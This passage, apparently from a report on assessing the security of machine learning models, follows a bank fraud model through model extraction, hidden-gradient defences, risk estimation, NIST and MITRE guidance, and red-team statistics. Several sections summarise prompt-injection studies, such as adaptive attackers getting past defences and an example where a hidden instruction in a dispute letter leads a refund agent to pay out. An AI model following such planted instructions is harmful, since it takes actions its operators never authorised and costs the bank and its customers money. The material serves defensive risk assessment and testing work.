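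Researchers then began using the list as a test for defences to pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argued that the list doesn't work as a test, because some defences hide their slopes without showing any of the usual signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

The same problem has continued to appear. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a defence that combined several noisy versions of each image at different resolutions. Its accuracy on one set of photographs was 62% under a standard set of automated attacks, but 11% under attacks designed for this defence. Part of the original evidence for the defence was that an attacker's changes to an image looked meaningful to people.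 For example, an attack that aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model can have slopes that people can interpret and still be easy to fool. So making a model easier to understand doesn't in itself make it safer either.

A model's slopes can be hidden by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested models that read marks on ballot papers and found that some had slopes of exactly zero. The models often gave one answer a probability of 1 and the other 0, and the computer's limited numerical precision wiped out the small differences that an attack would follow. An evaluator who ran an ordinary attack could easily have mistaken this for security. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the research, reports that no single procedure yet checks for hidden slopes in all the kinds of system now in use.

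Defences for language models must also be tested against attackers who have adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports tests in which two defences against prompt injection let as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeed. More than 95% of attacks that adjusted to the defences succeeded.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that reviewers expect new defences to be almost perfect but judge new attacks much more leniently. The history of the ensemble defence offers some support for this. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found a bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation that allowed changes to the images ten times larger than the defence's limit. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but a security team should check a claimed attack as carefully as a claimed defence.

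### When concealment does help

The best recent evidence in favour of secrecy comes from Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They asked whether a defender should reveal that a model has been trained or built to resist attack. Their attacker can't query the target, and instead prepares an altered image on a substitute model and sends it once, hoping that it also fools the target.

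The researchers ran nine attacks across 181 image classifiers, some defended and some not, using two standard sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On average, attackers did better when the substitute matched the target in whether it was defended. With one attack on CIFAR-10, switching to a defended substitute raised the extra errors in defended targets from 3.4 to 17.2 percentage points. An attacker therefore has a reason to find out whether the target is defended.

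Fenaux and colleagues treated the situation as a game to find out how much this knowledge helps. The table gives the target's error rate on ImageNet for the same attack.

| | Target is undefended | Target is defended |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute is undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Substitute is defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who openly uses a defended model will face an attacker with a defended substitute, and the model's error rate will be 36.41%. A defender who conceals the choice can do slightly better by picking a model at random each time, undefended with probability 21.53% and defended otherwise. An attacker with an undefended substitute then causes an error rate of 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01, or about 36.07%, and a defended substitute gives the same result. Concealment therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, or about 34 images in every 10,000.

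The researchers tried nine attacks on each of two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In 11 of these 18 cases, openness worsened the defender's result by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. In the other seven it made no difference. A real attacker could also choose among the nine attacks. When the researchers allowed for this, openness made no difference on CIFAR-10 and worsened the defender's result by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

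These figures assume an attacker who reasons well about what the defender might do. Secrecy helps the defender more against one who doesn't. An attacker who used only undefended substitutes, as earlier benchmarks did, would cause 12.58 points less damage on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 points less on ImageNet than one who considered both defended and undefended ones. Keeping the defense secret may therefore help considerably if the attacker guesses poorly, but any attacker who has read the study can avoid this mistake.

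The study supports only the claim that hiding whether a model is defended can reduce the success of transfer attacks on image classifiers, usually by a little. The advantage in the game also comes from uncertainty about which model will handle a particular image. The bank could announce that it used an undefended model 21.53% of the time and lose nothing, as long as each choice remained random and secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

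The study provides no evidence that opacity protects a model. Fenaux and colleagues didn't test explanations, and their game doesn't depend on whether the defender understands the model. Defending the model also mattered far more than concealing the defence. On CIFAR-10, the most effective attack against undefended models produced an error rate of 98.43%, compared with 29.47% for the most effective attack against defended models. The researchers suspect that secrecy would help more if defenders could choose among several very different defences, but they haven't tested this.

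### Do explanations give a model away?

If outputs let an attacker copy a model, explanations might let them do it faster. Andrew Burt's warning in Harvard Business Review was partly about this, and a simple calculation supports it. Many explanations report how much each feature affected the score. In a logistic regression, the effects per unit of all the features are the model's weights. If the bank told the dishonest merchant that each $100 adds 0.4 to the log-odds and that a foreign payment adds 1.5, the merchant would need only one score to calculate the constant. For a model with 20 features, one detailed explanation would replace 21 queries.

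For a neural network, this kind of explanation describes the slopes only near one payment. It still saves the attacker one query per feature, which matters a great deal for a 10,304-pixel image but much less for a payment with 20 features.

Tramèr and colleagues provide some practical evidence from BigML, a service that hosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether the amount exceeds $500, until it reaches an answer. BigML's responses listed the features that the tree had used, which is a simple form of explanation. The service also accepted inputs with some features left blank. The researchers used both to work out the tree from the top, one test at a time. For a tree trained on tax records, this cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. The experiment didn't separate the effects of the list and the blank features, and the slower attack,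 which used neither, also copied the tree perfectly.

In the 2019 cases, too, information meant for customers helped outsiders who wanted to defeat the products, even though it was not a full explanation. Proofpoint put scores in email headers so that customers could see how the filter had rated their mail, and Cylance's detailed logs let the researchers check each attempt.

The amount of detail therefore matters. Telling a customer that the bank declined a payment because of its size and location reveals much less than giving the numerical effect of every feature. But withholding explanations protects very little if the same interface returns precise scores for unlimited queries, because an attacker can directly measure how the score changes with each feature.

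### Delay and protection

Secrecy, complexity and query limits can still help by delaying an attacker. Suppose the bank allows each outside user 50 queries a day. At the average query counts Tramèr and colleagues found for simple linear models, an attacker who sees scores could finish a copy on the first day. One who sees only approvals and refusals would need about 17 days for a copy that matches the original on over 99% of inputs, or about six weeks with the slower boundary search. If the bank retrains the model every two weeks, it will have changed before that attacker finishes, although an attack prepared on the old version may still work on the new one.

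The delay may also shrink without the bank noticing. In *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, Elze (2026) describes how TrustedSec, a security consultancy, tested five commercial security products. Language models helped cut work that had taken skilled analysts weeks to days, though people still had to check the results. TrustedSec has published no data from these tests, and it sells security services. Elze acknowledges that suppliers can use the same tools on their own products and have the advantage of source code. But a supplier has to test a fix and distribute it to every customer, which can take weeks or months, while an attacker can use a discovery as soon as it works.

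A tester can measure the bank's protection by assuming that the thief already has a perfect copy of the fraud model and estimating how much the thief could still steal. Under that assumption, a hidden slope adds no protection. Adversarial training may still help, and so may controls outside the model. For example, if the bank capped each card's spending at $500 a day, a thief who knew the cap and every weight in the model could still take no more than that from each card per day.

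## How can a security leader assess the risk of a model nobody can explain?

A security leader can learn most of what they need to know about the fraud model without being able to explain its scores. The bank can find out who sends payments to the model, how much money could leave before anyone noticed a failure, and who can switch the model off. The data scientists have to supply other facts, such as where the training labels come from and which inputs the model handles badly.

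An assessment combines this knowledge in seven steps. The bank finds the systems in use, records the details of each, writes a threat model, estimates impact and likelihood, chooses controls, decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and reassesses when the model changes. No accepted single security score exists, although one would be quicker to use. *Trusting the Needle in the Haystack*, by Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, reports on 20 interviews at 15 organisations. Interviewees often said that such a score would help managers check systems against a minimum standard.

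### The published guides in late 2026

Several guides help with parts of the work, including three from NIST. NIST has finished only one of the three, the attack catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through NIST's general cybersecurity framework and describes what changes when AI is involved. The third, a set of "control overlays" that adapt NIST's standard list of security controls to AI, is so far an outline that NIST (2026) released for a January workshop.

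Outside government, the US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of the methods attackers use against AI systems. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes ranked lists of common risks. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small US research group, has published two architectural risk analyses, which look for weaknesses in a system's design.

| Guide | Status in early December 2026 | Where it helps most |
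|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue (AI 100-2) | March 2025 edition is current; comments on a draft successor close on 18 December | Threat model |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft from December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments | Finding systems and recording their data |
| Control overlays | Outline from January 2026 | Controls and reassessment |
| MITRE ATLAS | Rolling updates | Threat model |
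| OWASP lists | List for language models dated 2025; separate lists for machine learning and AI agents | Quick check for common risks |
| Berryville analyses | 2020 for machine learning, 2024 for large language models | Design review |

The NIST drafts may appear under new names because a September 2026 executive order directed US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The profile's project page is now *Cyber SI Profile*, and the overlays have moved to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST had planned to release the first overlay for comment by the end of June 2026, but in late October the overlay page still offered only the January outline.

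### Find the systems, including the unapproved ones

Staff often use AI tools that nobody has approved, a practice known as shadow AI. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Leaders at 26 of the 27 described the practice as common, and one estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" did it. The users included administrators with privileged access. The remaining organisation attributed the difference to blocking unapproved tools early and comprehensively.

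These are leaders' impressions rather than measurements, and no bank took part. The interviewees described people typing into public chatbots, not AI agents acting alone, and the researchers found no major incidents. But the study identifies three ways such use weakens security, and all three could easily occur at the bank. An investigator might paste customers' dispute letters into a public chatbot, which sends the data outside the bank's controls. The supplier of the bank's case-management software might add an AI summariser in a routine update, so a product the bank approved last year would do something nobody has assessed. And if nobody logs what staff asked or what the tool answered, the bank can't reconstruct events after a mistake.

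The security team can look for all this without understanding any model. It can search network records for connections to AI services, check card purchases and access keys, and read suppliers' release notes. Megas and colleagues suggest sorting network traffic by whether it comes from staff, ordinary automated jobs, internal AI tools, or outside. They also recommend watching connections to sites where teams download models and datasets. These checks won't show what an investigator does on a personal phone, so the security leader should also ask people directly, and will get better answers by promising not to punish them.

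Data scientists know about systems that a network search would miss, such as an old version of the fraud model that still runs as a backup. They may also know that the credit department uses the fraud scores to set card limits, so a thief who fools the model would also get a higher limit.

Many organisations have had no process for dealing with what such a search finds. Cisco cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% reported having a way to assess the security of AI tools before deployment.

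### Record what each system can reach

The next step is to write down enough about each system for someone outside the data science team to see what could go wrong. The bank's record for the fraud model might look like this.

| What to record | Entry for the fraud model | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Scores every card payment; the bank automatically blocks high scores | Head of card fraud |
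| Training data | Three years of payments, with labels based on customers' disputes | Data scientists |
| Components | Model version, date of last training, software libraries, any downloaded model | Machine learning engineers |
| Access | Payment software, four analysts, one partner merchant | Security team |
| Permissions | Can read payment histories; can't move money or change accounts | Security team |
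| Owner | Head of card fraud | Senior management |

People without accounts can also learn something from the model by seeing the effects of its scores, so the record should include them. A thief at a till, for example, has no account on the scoring interface but still sees each approval or refusal.

Programs need entries, just as people do. NIST's outline recommends considering a separate identity for each training pipeline, scoring service and monitoring tool, with access only to the data and model files it needs. If the bank's scoring service shared an account with its training pipeline, an intruder who took over the scoring service could also tamper with the training data.

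Data deserves the most care, and Megas and colleagues rank data inventories above software inventories for organisations securing their own AI. They recommend recording where each dataset came from and how the training program transforms it in memory, because an unexplained change may indicate poisoning. The security team can store a digital fingerprint of each file and raise an alarm when the file changes, but only the data scientists can tell whether there was a good reason for a change, such as an edit to 5,000 labels.

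A fingerprint can't prove that a model from an outside source is safe. One of the people Shukla and colleagues interviewed asked how anyone could know that a downloaded model hadn't been manipulated. A matching fingerprint shows that the bank received the file the publisher released, but that file may already have contained a backdoor.

### Write the threat model

With this record, the security team can draft most of the threat model on its own. For the fraud model, the draft might describe three attackers:

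- A group with 200 stolen cards sees only approvals and refusals. It splits large purchases into small ones until they go through, then resells the goods.
- The partner merchant queries the scoring interface, copies the model and sells advice to such groups.
- A set of customers poison the training data by making odd payments to one another and disputing none of them.

The data scientists then correct the draft. They know that a thief can't easily change a card's history, so a feature based on the past month's spending is harder to manipulate than one based on the current payment. They also know how soon the bank uses a payment for training. If it waits 60 days for disputes first, the third attack needs at least that long to have any effect.

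The guides are most useful here for spotting omissions. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which suits questions about the model itself. ATLAS follows an attack from initial information gathering to the final damage. Many security teams will find its format familiar because it resembles ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary intrusions. ATLAS also draws attention to the early steps, which the bank may be able to detect before an attacker reaches the model.

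Berryville's 2020 analysis starts with the system's design instead of the attacker. It divides a typical machine learning system into nine components, such as the raw data, the learning algorithm and the outputs, and lists 78 risks, some of which can arise without an attacker. The 2024 analysis lists 81 risks for large language models. It places 23 of them inside the supplier's model, where a customer can neither inspect nor fix them, so a bank that buys a language model would need to ask the supplier about them.

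OWASP's lists are shorter and easier to use in a meeting. The 2025 list for language models puts prompt injection first, as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) notes. Prompt injection matters for a tool that summarises dispute letters but not for the fraud model.

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) judged that ATLAS and OWASP covered AI security fully but the system's life cycle only in part, while NIST's catalogue covered the life cycle fully but AI security only in part. None of the three fully covered AI agents that use tools. The comparison is useful as a list of gaps to check, but its writers work for Cisco and rated Cisco's own framework as fully covering all seven categories. According to NIST (2026), the November draft of its catalogue concentrates on attacks on AI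 agents and adds a separate index of them.

Threat models for AI can also go out of date without the security team noticing. Megas and colleagues point out that new prompt injection techniques are more likely to appear in AI research papers than in the sources security teams normally follow. A data scientist who already reads those papers can tell the security team which techniques apply to the bank.

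### Estimate the impact and likelihood

Suppose the group with stolen cards finds a gap that affects a quarter of all attempted fraud. The model's block rate for that quarter falls from 90% to 50%, and nobody notices for three months. With $10 million of attempted fraud a year, the extra loss is

$10,000,000 × ¼ (share of fraud) × ¼ (of a year) × (0.90 − 0.50) = $250,000

If the chance of such an attack is between 10% and 40% a year, the expected loss is between $25,000 and $100,000 a year. This is a long-run average. In any single year, the bank would lose either nothing extra or about $250,000.

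The bank has records for only two of these numbers, the $10 million and the 90%, and even those depend on customers reporting fraud. The other inputs are guesses, yet they matter most. Because the formula multiplies them together, doubling the share of fraud affected, the time unnoticed or the yearly chance doubles the result.

The table starts from a 20% yearly chance, which gives an expected loss of $50,000, and changes one input at a time. The ranges are assumptions too, and a real bank should set its own.

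| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted fraud | $10 million | $9 million to $11 million | $45,000 to $55,000 |
| Share of fraud affected | 25% | 10% to 50% | $20,000 to $100,000 |
| Block rate during the attack | 50% | 70% to 10% | $25,000 to $100,000 |
| Time unnoticed | 3 months | 1 to 12 months | $17,000 to $200,000 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 20% | 10% to 40% | $25,000 to $100,000 |

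The expected loss would be $1,500 a year if every input took its most favourable value and $1.76 million if every input took its worst. Neither combination is likely, but a board that sees only the $50,000 figure will think the bank knows the expected loss far more precisely than it does.

The estimate of how long the attack would go unnoticed has the widest range, and the security team can improve it without understanding the model. The team could run a drill in which authorised staff make fake fraudulent payments, and time how long it takes anyone to raise the alarm. It could also estimate the time from the bank's fraud losses. The bank normally misses about $83,000 of fraud a month, and this attack would add another $83,000. A simple alert on monthly losses should catch a doubling, but only after customers have disputed the payments, which may take weeks.

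If the attack stays the same size, detecting it in half the time halves the loss. Early detection saves more if the fraud spreads. Suppose the affected share grows steadily from nothing to 50% over the three months. The total loss is still $250,000, but stopping the attack halfway reduces it to $62,500, a quarter as much.

Data scientists can narrow the two estimates that concern the model, which are the share of fraud affected and the block rate during an attack. They can take past frauds, change the features a thief controls, and measure how many get past the model, although this tests only the attacks they thought to try.

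The yearly chance is the hardest number to improve. Megas and colleagues ask organisations to record both impact and likelihood, and suggest using ATLAS to help with the impacts. But a catalogue of what attackers can do doesn't measure how often they do it to banks, so the estimate has to come from the bank's own fraud history and whatever other banks will share.

### Choose controls around the model as well as in it

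Data scientists are responsible for the controls inside the model. They can train the model on altered payments, remove features that a thief can easily manipulate, or add noise during training to protect customers' records. Any of these may make the model less accurate on ordinary payments, and the data scientists have to say by how much.

The security team can build controls around the model without examining how it works inside. These include query limits, separate accounts, spending caps on cards, alarms on losses, and simple rules to fall back on if the bank must switch off the model. Much of this is ordinary security work. NIST's outline gives eleven worked examples of controls for predictive models, such as the bank's, and five of them are already in NIST's standard baseline for systems of moderate importance. For these five, the outline mainly explains how to apply the existing control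 to a model. For example, the baseline requires an organisation to limit access rights, and the outline extends this to training pipelines.

The loss calculation helps the bank decide what a control is worth. Suppose better monitoring costs $30,000 a year and halves the time an attack goes unnoticed, from three months to six weeks. If that saves $125,000 per attack, the monitoring pays for itself when the yearly chance of an attack is above 24%. The security leader only needs to judge whether the chance is likely to be above or below that figure, not estimate it exactly.

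A second control might hold a payment for review when a card makes several purchases at similar shops within an hour. If this rule raised the block rate during an attack from 50% to 70%, it would also halve the loss. On its own, the rule would reduce the expected loss by $12,500 to $50,000 a year. If the bank had already improved its monitoring, the rule would save half as much, $6,250 to $25,000, because each attack would already cost less.

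The rule would also delay some genuine payments. If it delayed 500 a month, at $2 each in staff time, it would cost $12,000 a year, which is more than the lower estimate of its savings once monitoring improves. Data scientists can estimate the number of delays by running the rule on past payments before anyone switches it on.

### Decide whether to accept what remains

With both controls in place, the expected loss falls to between $6,250 and $25,000 a year. Somebody then has to decide whether the bank can accept that risk, should spend more to reduce it, or should stop using the model. Who should sign the risk acceptance depends on how the organisation assigns authority, but what it should contain is fairly clear.

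The bank might record that groups with stolen cards can still evade version 14 of the fraud model, and that the expected loss is $6,250 to $25,000 a year. It should also record a bad case, because an average hides it. If the new monitoring failed and an attack ran for a whole year, the bank would lose $500,000. The record should include the controls these figures depend on and the date the risk acceptance expires.

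The data scientists list the model's known weaknesses in plain language, including any that testing found and nobody fixed. The security team reports which controls are in place. If the monitoring is planned but not yet running, only the review rule is reducing the loss, and the person accepting the risk is accepting a loss of $12,500 to $50,000 a year.

*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), an October draft from NIST, recommends using registers of technology risk as input to an enterprise-wide risk profile. This is a good reason to express the fraud model's risk in money. Senior managers can compare $25,000 a year with the expected losses from phishing or bad loans, which is hard to do with a rating of "medium".

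No amount of spending will remove the risk from a language model. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, the attack catalogue's lead author, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the constraints meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. The argument extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which showed that no finite set of axioms can settle every question in mathematics. The proof doesn't show how to find the prompts that get through or how much effort finding one takes. A bank can still make attacks harder, but nobody should sign a statement that a language model is secure against prompt injection.

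### Reassess when the model changes

Unlike an ordinary program, a model can behave differently whenever the bank retrains it, even if nobody changes its code. NIST's outline warns that minor configuration changes could also significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. It recommends checking for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

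If the bank retrains the model every two weeks, it can't repeat the full assessment each time. It is more practical to run an automated test after each retraining and repeat the full assessment only after a larger change, such as a new data source, a new type of model, new users or a new use for the scores. The automated test runs a fixed set of altered payments through the new version and compares its block rate with the previous version's.

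The security team can detect a change to the model because its file's fingerprint will be different. Data scientists have to judge whether the change is significant. For example, swapping one software library for another may make no difference, while adding a feature based on the customer's phone could give thieves something new to manipulate.

Hosted models are harder to track, since the supplier may update the model without changing its name. The bank could send the same 200 test inputs every day and investigate if the answers shift. Some of a language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the data scientists would first have to measure how much variation is normal.

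For language models, Vassilev recommends continuous reassessment. Red teams keep searching for prompts that get past the guardrails, developers update the guardrails against each one, and the organisation prepares to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. According to NIST, the aim is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. That aim is sensible for the bank too, though an intelligence agency can afford far more than a thief with stolen cards.

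### Should the bank assess the model alone or the whole system?

Researchers disagree about whether to test a model by itself or as part of the system around it. Testing the model by itself gives the attacker direct and unlimited access to it. Athalye and colleagues encouraged this approach and argued that evaluators shouldn't artificially limit an attacker's computing power.

Testing a model under direct attack gives a result that doesn't depend on a secret staying secret, or on a firewall setting that somebody might change. The result also applies wherever the model is deployed. A supplier that sells one fraud model to 50 banks can't test it inside every bank's systems, but it can report how the model performs under direct attack.

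*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a paper from IBM Research and Stony Brook University, argues for assessing the whole system because an attacker has to find the system, gain access and study the model before exploiting it, and defenders can interfere at each stage. Researchers have paid little attention to those stages. For example, all 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM toolkit either filter the model's inputs or change the model itself.

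The paper's main example is a 2023 attack on a model for detecting hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attack assumed that a nurse or doctor had full access to the detection model. An attacker who also had complete knowledge of the access logs could disguise 77% of the target requests and 100% of the requests made as cover. With accurate knowledge of only 30% of the logs, these figures fell to 70% and 25%. Even 30% of the logs amounted to 24,749 requests in a week, while a physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140.

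*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* concludes that the attack would probably need help from technical staff, who could bypass the detection model anyway. The hospital would then have an insider problem that a stronger model wouldn't solve. The figure of 140 is probably too low, because it counts one request per patient and leaves out what the attacker learns from colleagues, but even ten times that figure would be far below 24,749.

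The system argument is weaker when the attacker's preparation is invisible or looks normal. An attacker who practises on a substitute model sends no suspicious queries to the real one. A thief who tries different purchases at a supermarket looks much like any other shopper, so the bank can't count on noticing the early stages of an attack.

Testing the model alone is not enough to assess an AI agent. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the Cyber AI Profile draft lacked guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. Suppose one language model at the bank summarises dispute letters and passes the summaries to an agent that can issue refunds. A test of the first model might find that it sometimes copies a hidden instruction into its summary. This seems like a minor fault unless the tester knows that the agent could follow the instruction and issue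 a refund.

The bank can use both kinds of test because they supply different numbers for the loss calculation. Attacking the model directly measures the block rate during an attack, and testing the system shows how long the attack would go unnoticed and how much a thief could take from each card. If the model test found that the block rate could fall to 10%, the extra loss over three months would be $500,000 instead of $250,000. A $500 daily cap on each card might keep the actual loss well below that. But if the bank later wanted to raise the cap for the holiday season, it would need the block rate from the model test to work out what the change could cost.

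## What do tests and past incidents reveal about the risk?

The bank's loss estimate depends on several numbers that nobody has measured, including the block rate during an attack and the yearly chance of an attack. Testers can measure the block rate by attacking the model, and past incident records may indicate how often criminals try. Both kinds of evidence are easy to misread, usually in ways that make the model look safer than it is.

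### What ordinary accuracy figures leave out

Data scientists normally judge a model on cases it hasn't seen. Suppose the bank's test set contains 100,000 past payments, of which 200 were fraudulent. The model blocks 180 of the frauds and, by mistake, 120 genuine payments. Data scientists would usually report three figures:

- Accuracy, the share of all payments that the model classifies correctly, is 99.86%.
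- Precision, the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent, is 60%.
- Recall, the share of frauds that the model blocks, is 90%.

Accuracy is almost useless here, because a model that blocked nothing would score 99.8%. The bank needs precision and recall, which show how many legitimate customers the model will block and how much ordinary fraud it will miss. But both are averages over the payments in the test set, and criminals can change the kinds of payment the model receives.

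Suppose ten of the 200 frauds were large purchases that thieves had split into small supermarket payments, and the model blocked only two of them. It blocked 178 of the other 190, so overall recall was 90%. If half of all fraud moved to split purchases, recall would drop to about 57%. If all of it did, recall would drop to 20%. These drops would occur without any change to the model or any mistake in the original test.

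### How much does a failed attack prove?

Red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with permission, measures this weakness directly. A successful attack proves that the weakness exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret.

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a fraudulent payment past the model, and every one fails. If each attempt had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 0.99%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts gives approximately the same upper limit.

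An attacker who succeeds in only 1% of tries is still likely to succeed eventually if they can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table uses the same calculation for the group with 200 stolen cards, assuming one try per card.

| Failed test attempts | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success with 200 cards at that rate |
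|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 18% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 4.9% |

To show that the group's chance of success is below 5%, the testers need about 58 failed attempts for every attempt the group can make. Even then, one success could be expensive, because the group can use the same method on its remaining cards.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts were small variations on ten ideas, they would provide little more evidence than ten attempts, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. The result applies only to the kind of attempt the testers made. After 300 failed supermarket purchases, the bank still doesn't know whether attempts with gift cards would succeed, or whether customers could poison the training data.

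An attacker who adapts doesn't have a fixed chance of success per try. Suppose a stolen card looks so suspicious that only payments under $50 get through. Testers who try 300 random amounts up to $10,000 have a 22% chance of getting no payment through. They would then correctly report a success rate below 1%, since the true rate for random amounts is 0.5%. But a thief who starts at $10,000 and halves the amount after each refusal gets through on the ninth try, with a payment of about $39.

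### Defences that passed fixed tests

In 2018, researchers broke most of a group of newly published defences for image classifiers by designing attacks for each one. Developers of defences for language models have often repeated the mistake of not testing against such tailored attacks, relying instead on a fixed list of known ones.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading fixed lists of attacks can be when testing AI agents that read untrusted text. It tested ten defences against prompt injection on five models, using a program that adapted its attacks to each defence. The program received only the success or failure of each attempt and used a language model to generate the next one. One defence, a filter trained to recognise injected instructions, stopped every attack on the fixed list when it protected GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but 28% of the adaptive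 attacks succeeded. Five defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero on that model, and more attacks got past four of them when the program adapted.

The exception was Progent, which restricts what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise hostile text. Several defences of this type gave real protection in the study, although many of the ten made the agent noticeably less useful. Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. For example, if an investigator asks an agent to do whatever a dispute letter requires, the attacker's text can define the task. A hidden request for a refund has little to do with the task when the investigator asks only for a two-sentence summary of the letter.

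*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who between them succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had never worked. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defence, so their figures don't show which defence is best.

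Models have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks collected from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then built an attacker from a group of AI agents that shared notes on what they had tried. It reliably got past models that had looked robust, and every model they tested was less resistant to more capable attacking agents.

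The researchers deliberately kept their test narrow. They switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, and the attacker's goal was usually harmless, such as making an agent that was booking a tutor also record a health reading. Harmful requests might have succeeded less often. But the finding about stronger attackers means that a test result can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

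*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a separate program that checked the model's answers before users saw them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Because the attacker learned from each round, 15,000 is better read as a measure of effort than as evidence that the success rate is below 0.02%, which it almost certainly would be if the attacks had been independent. The better reason to trust such a filter is that an attacker can't persuade an ordinary program to ignore its rules, although the filter could still miss a disguised secret.

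An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons other than a strong defence. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method of training models to resist prompt injection and tests it with a published attack program that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper warns that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues point to a 2020 study that broke thirteen image defences, all of which had passed adaptive tests by their own designers.

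The number of attempts does not show how hard an attack was. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, past seven machine learning detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The winning pair used the fewest queries and relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. They finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, but spent some of that time waiting to see how their rivals did. One person working alone took 12 days and 608 queries. The team that used 9,982 queries had probably automated most of the work. A limit of 500 queries would have stopped two of the four teams but would not have affected the winners.

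A report on the bank's fraud model should give the testers' access, skills, hours and number of attempts, and whether they changed tactics in response to the results. Without those details, readers can't tell whether "no successful attacks" followed a month of work by specialists or an afternoon of trying attacks from a list on the internet.

### How organisations limit their own red teams

Managers can also decide much of a test's result in advance. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who worked on or close to red teaming of generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). More than half had less than a year's experience of the work.

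Testing often came late in development. Eleven participants described tests that began after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release, when a serious finding means expensive rework. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win. Another red team found that it could pause the sensors supplying a weather-prediction system. The defenders had no way to repair the flaw, which lay in the system's basic design, and managers ordered the red team to stop attacking.

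In other cases, the instructions limited what testers could find. An outside expert tested a government chatbot by trying to make it produce any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on an official list. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry because it expected regulators to target the least compliant. Another participant thought that testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model looked for the faults the training suggested and became less inventive.

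Red teams also tended to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. On another, four part-time interns made up the entire red team.

The sample was small and came from one country, and the participants' average age was 26. Ren and colleagues excluded testers whose work didn't involve harm to users, so most participants were looking for offensive or misleading output rather than fraud or stolen models. But the pressure on them had little to do with the type of fault. A bank about to launch a fraud model has the same reason to dislike a serious finding. If a manager has told the testers not to test supermarket purchases, a board member who reads "300 attempts, no successes" has no way of knowing that those purchases were excluded.

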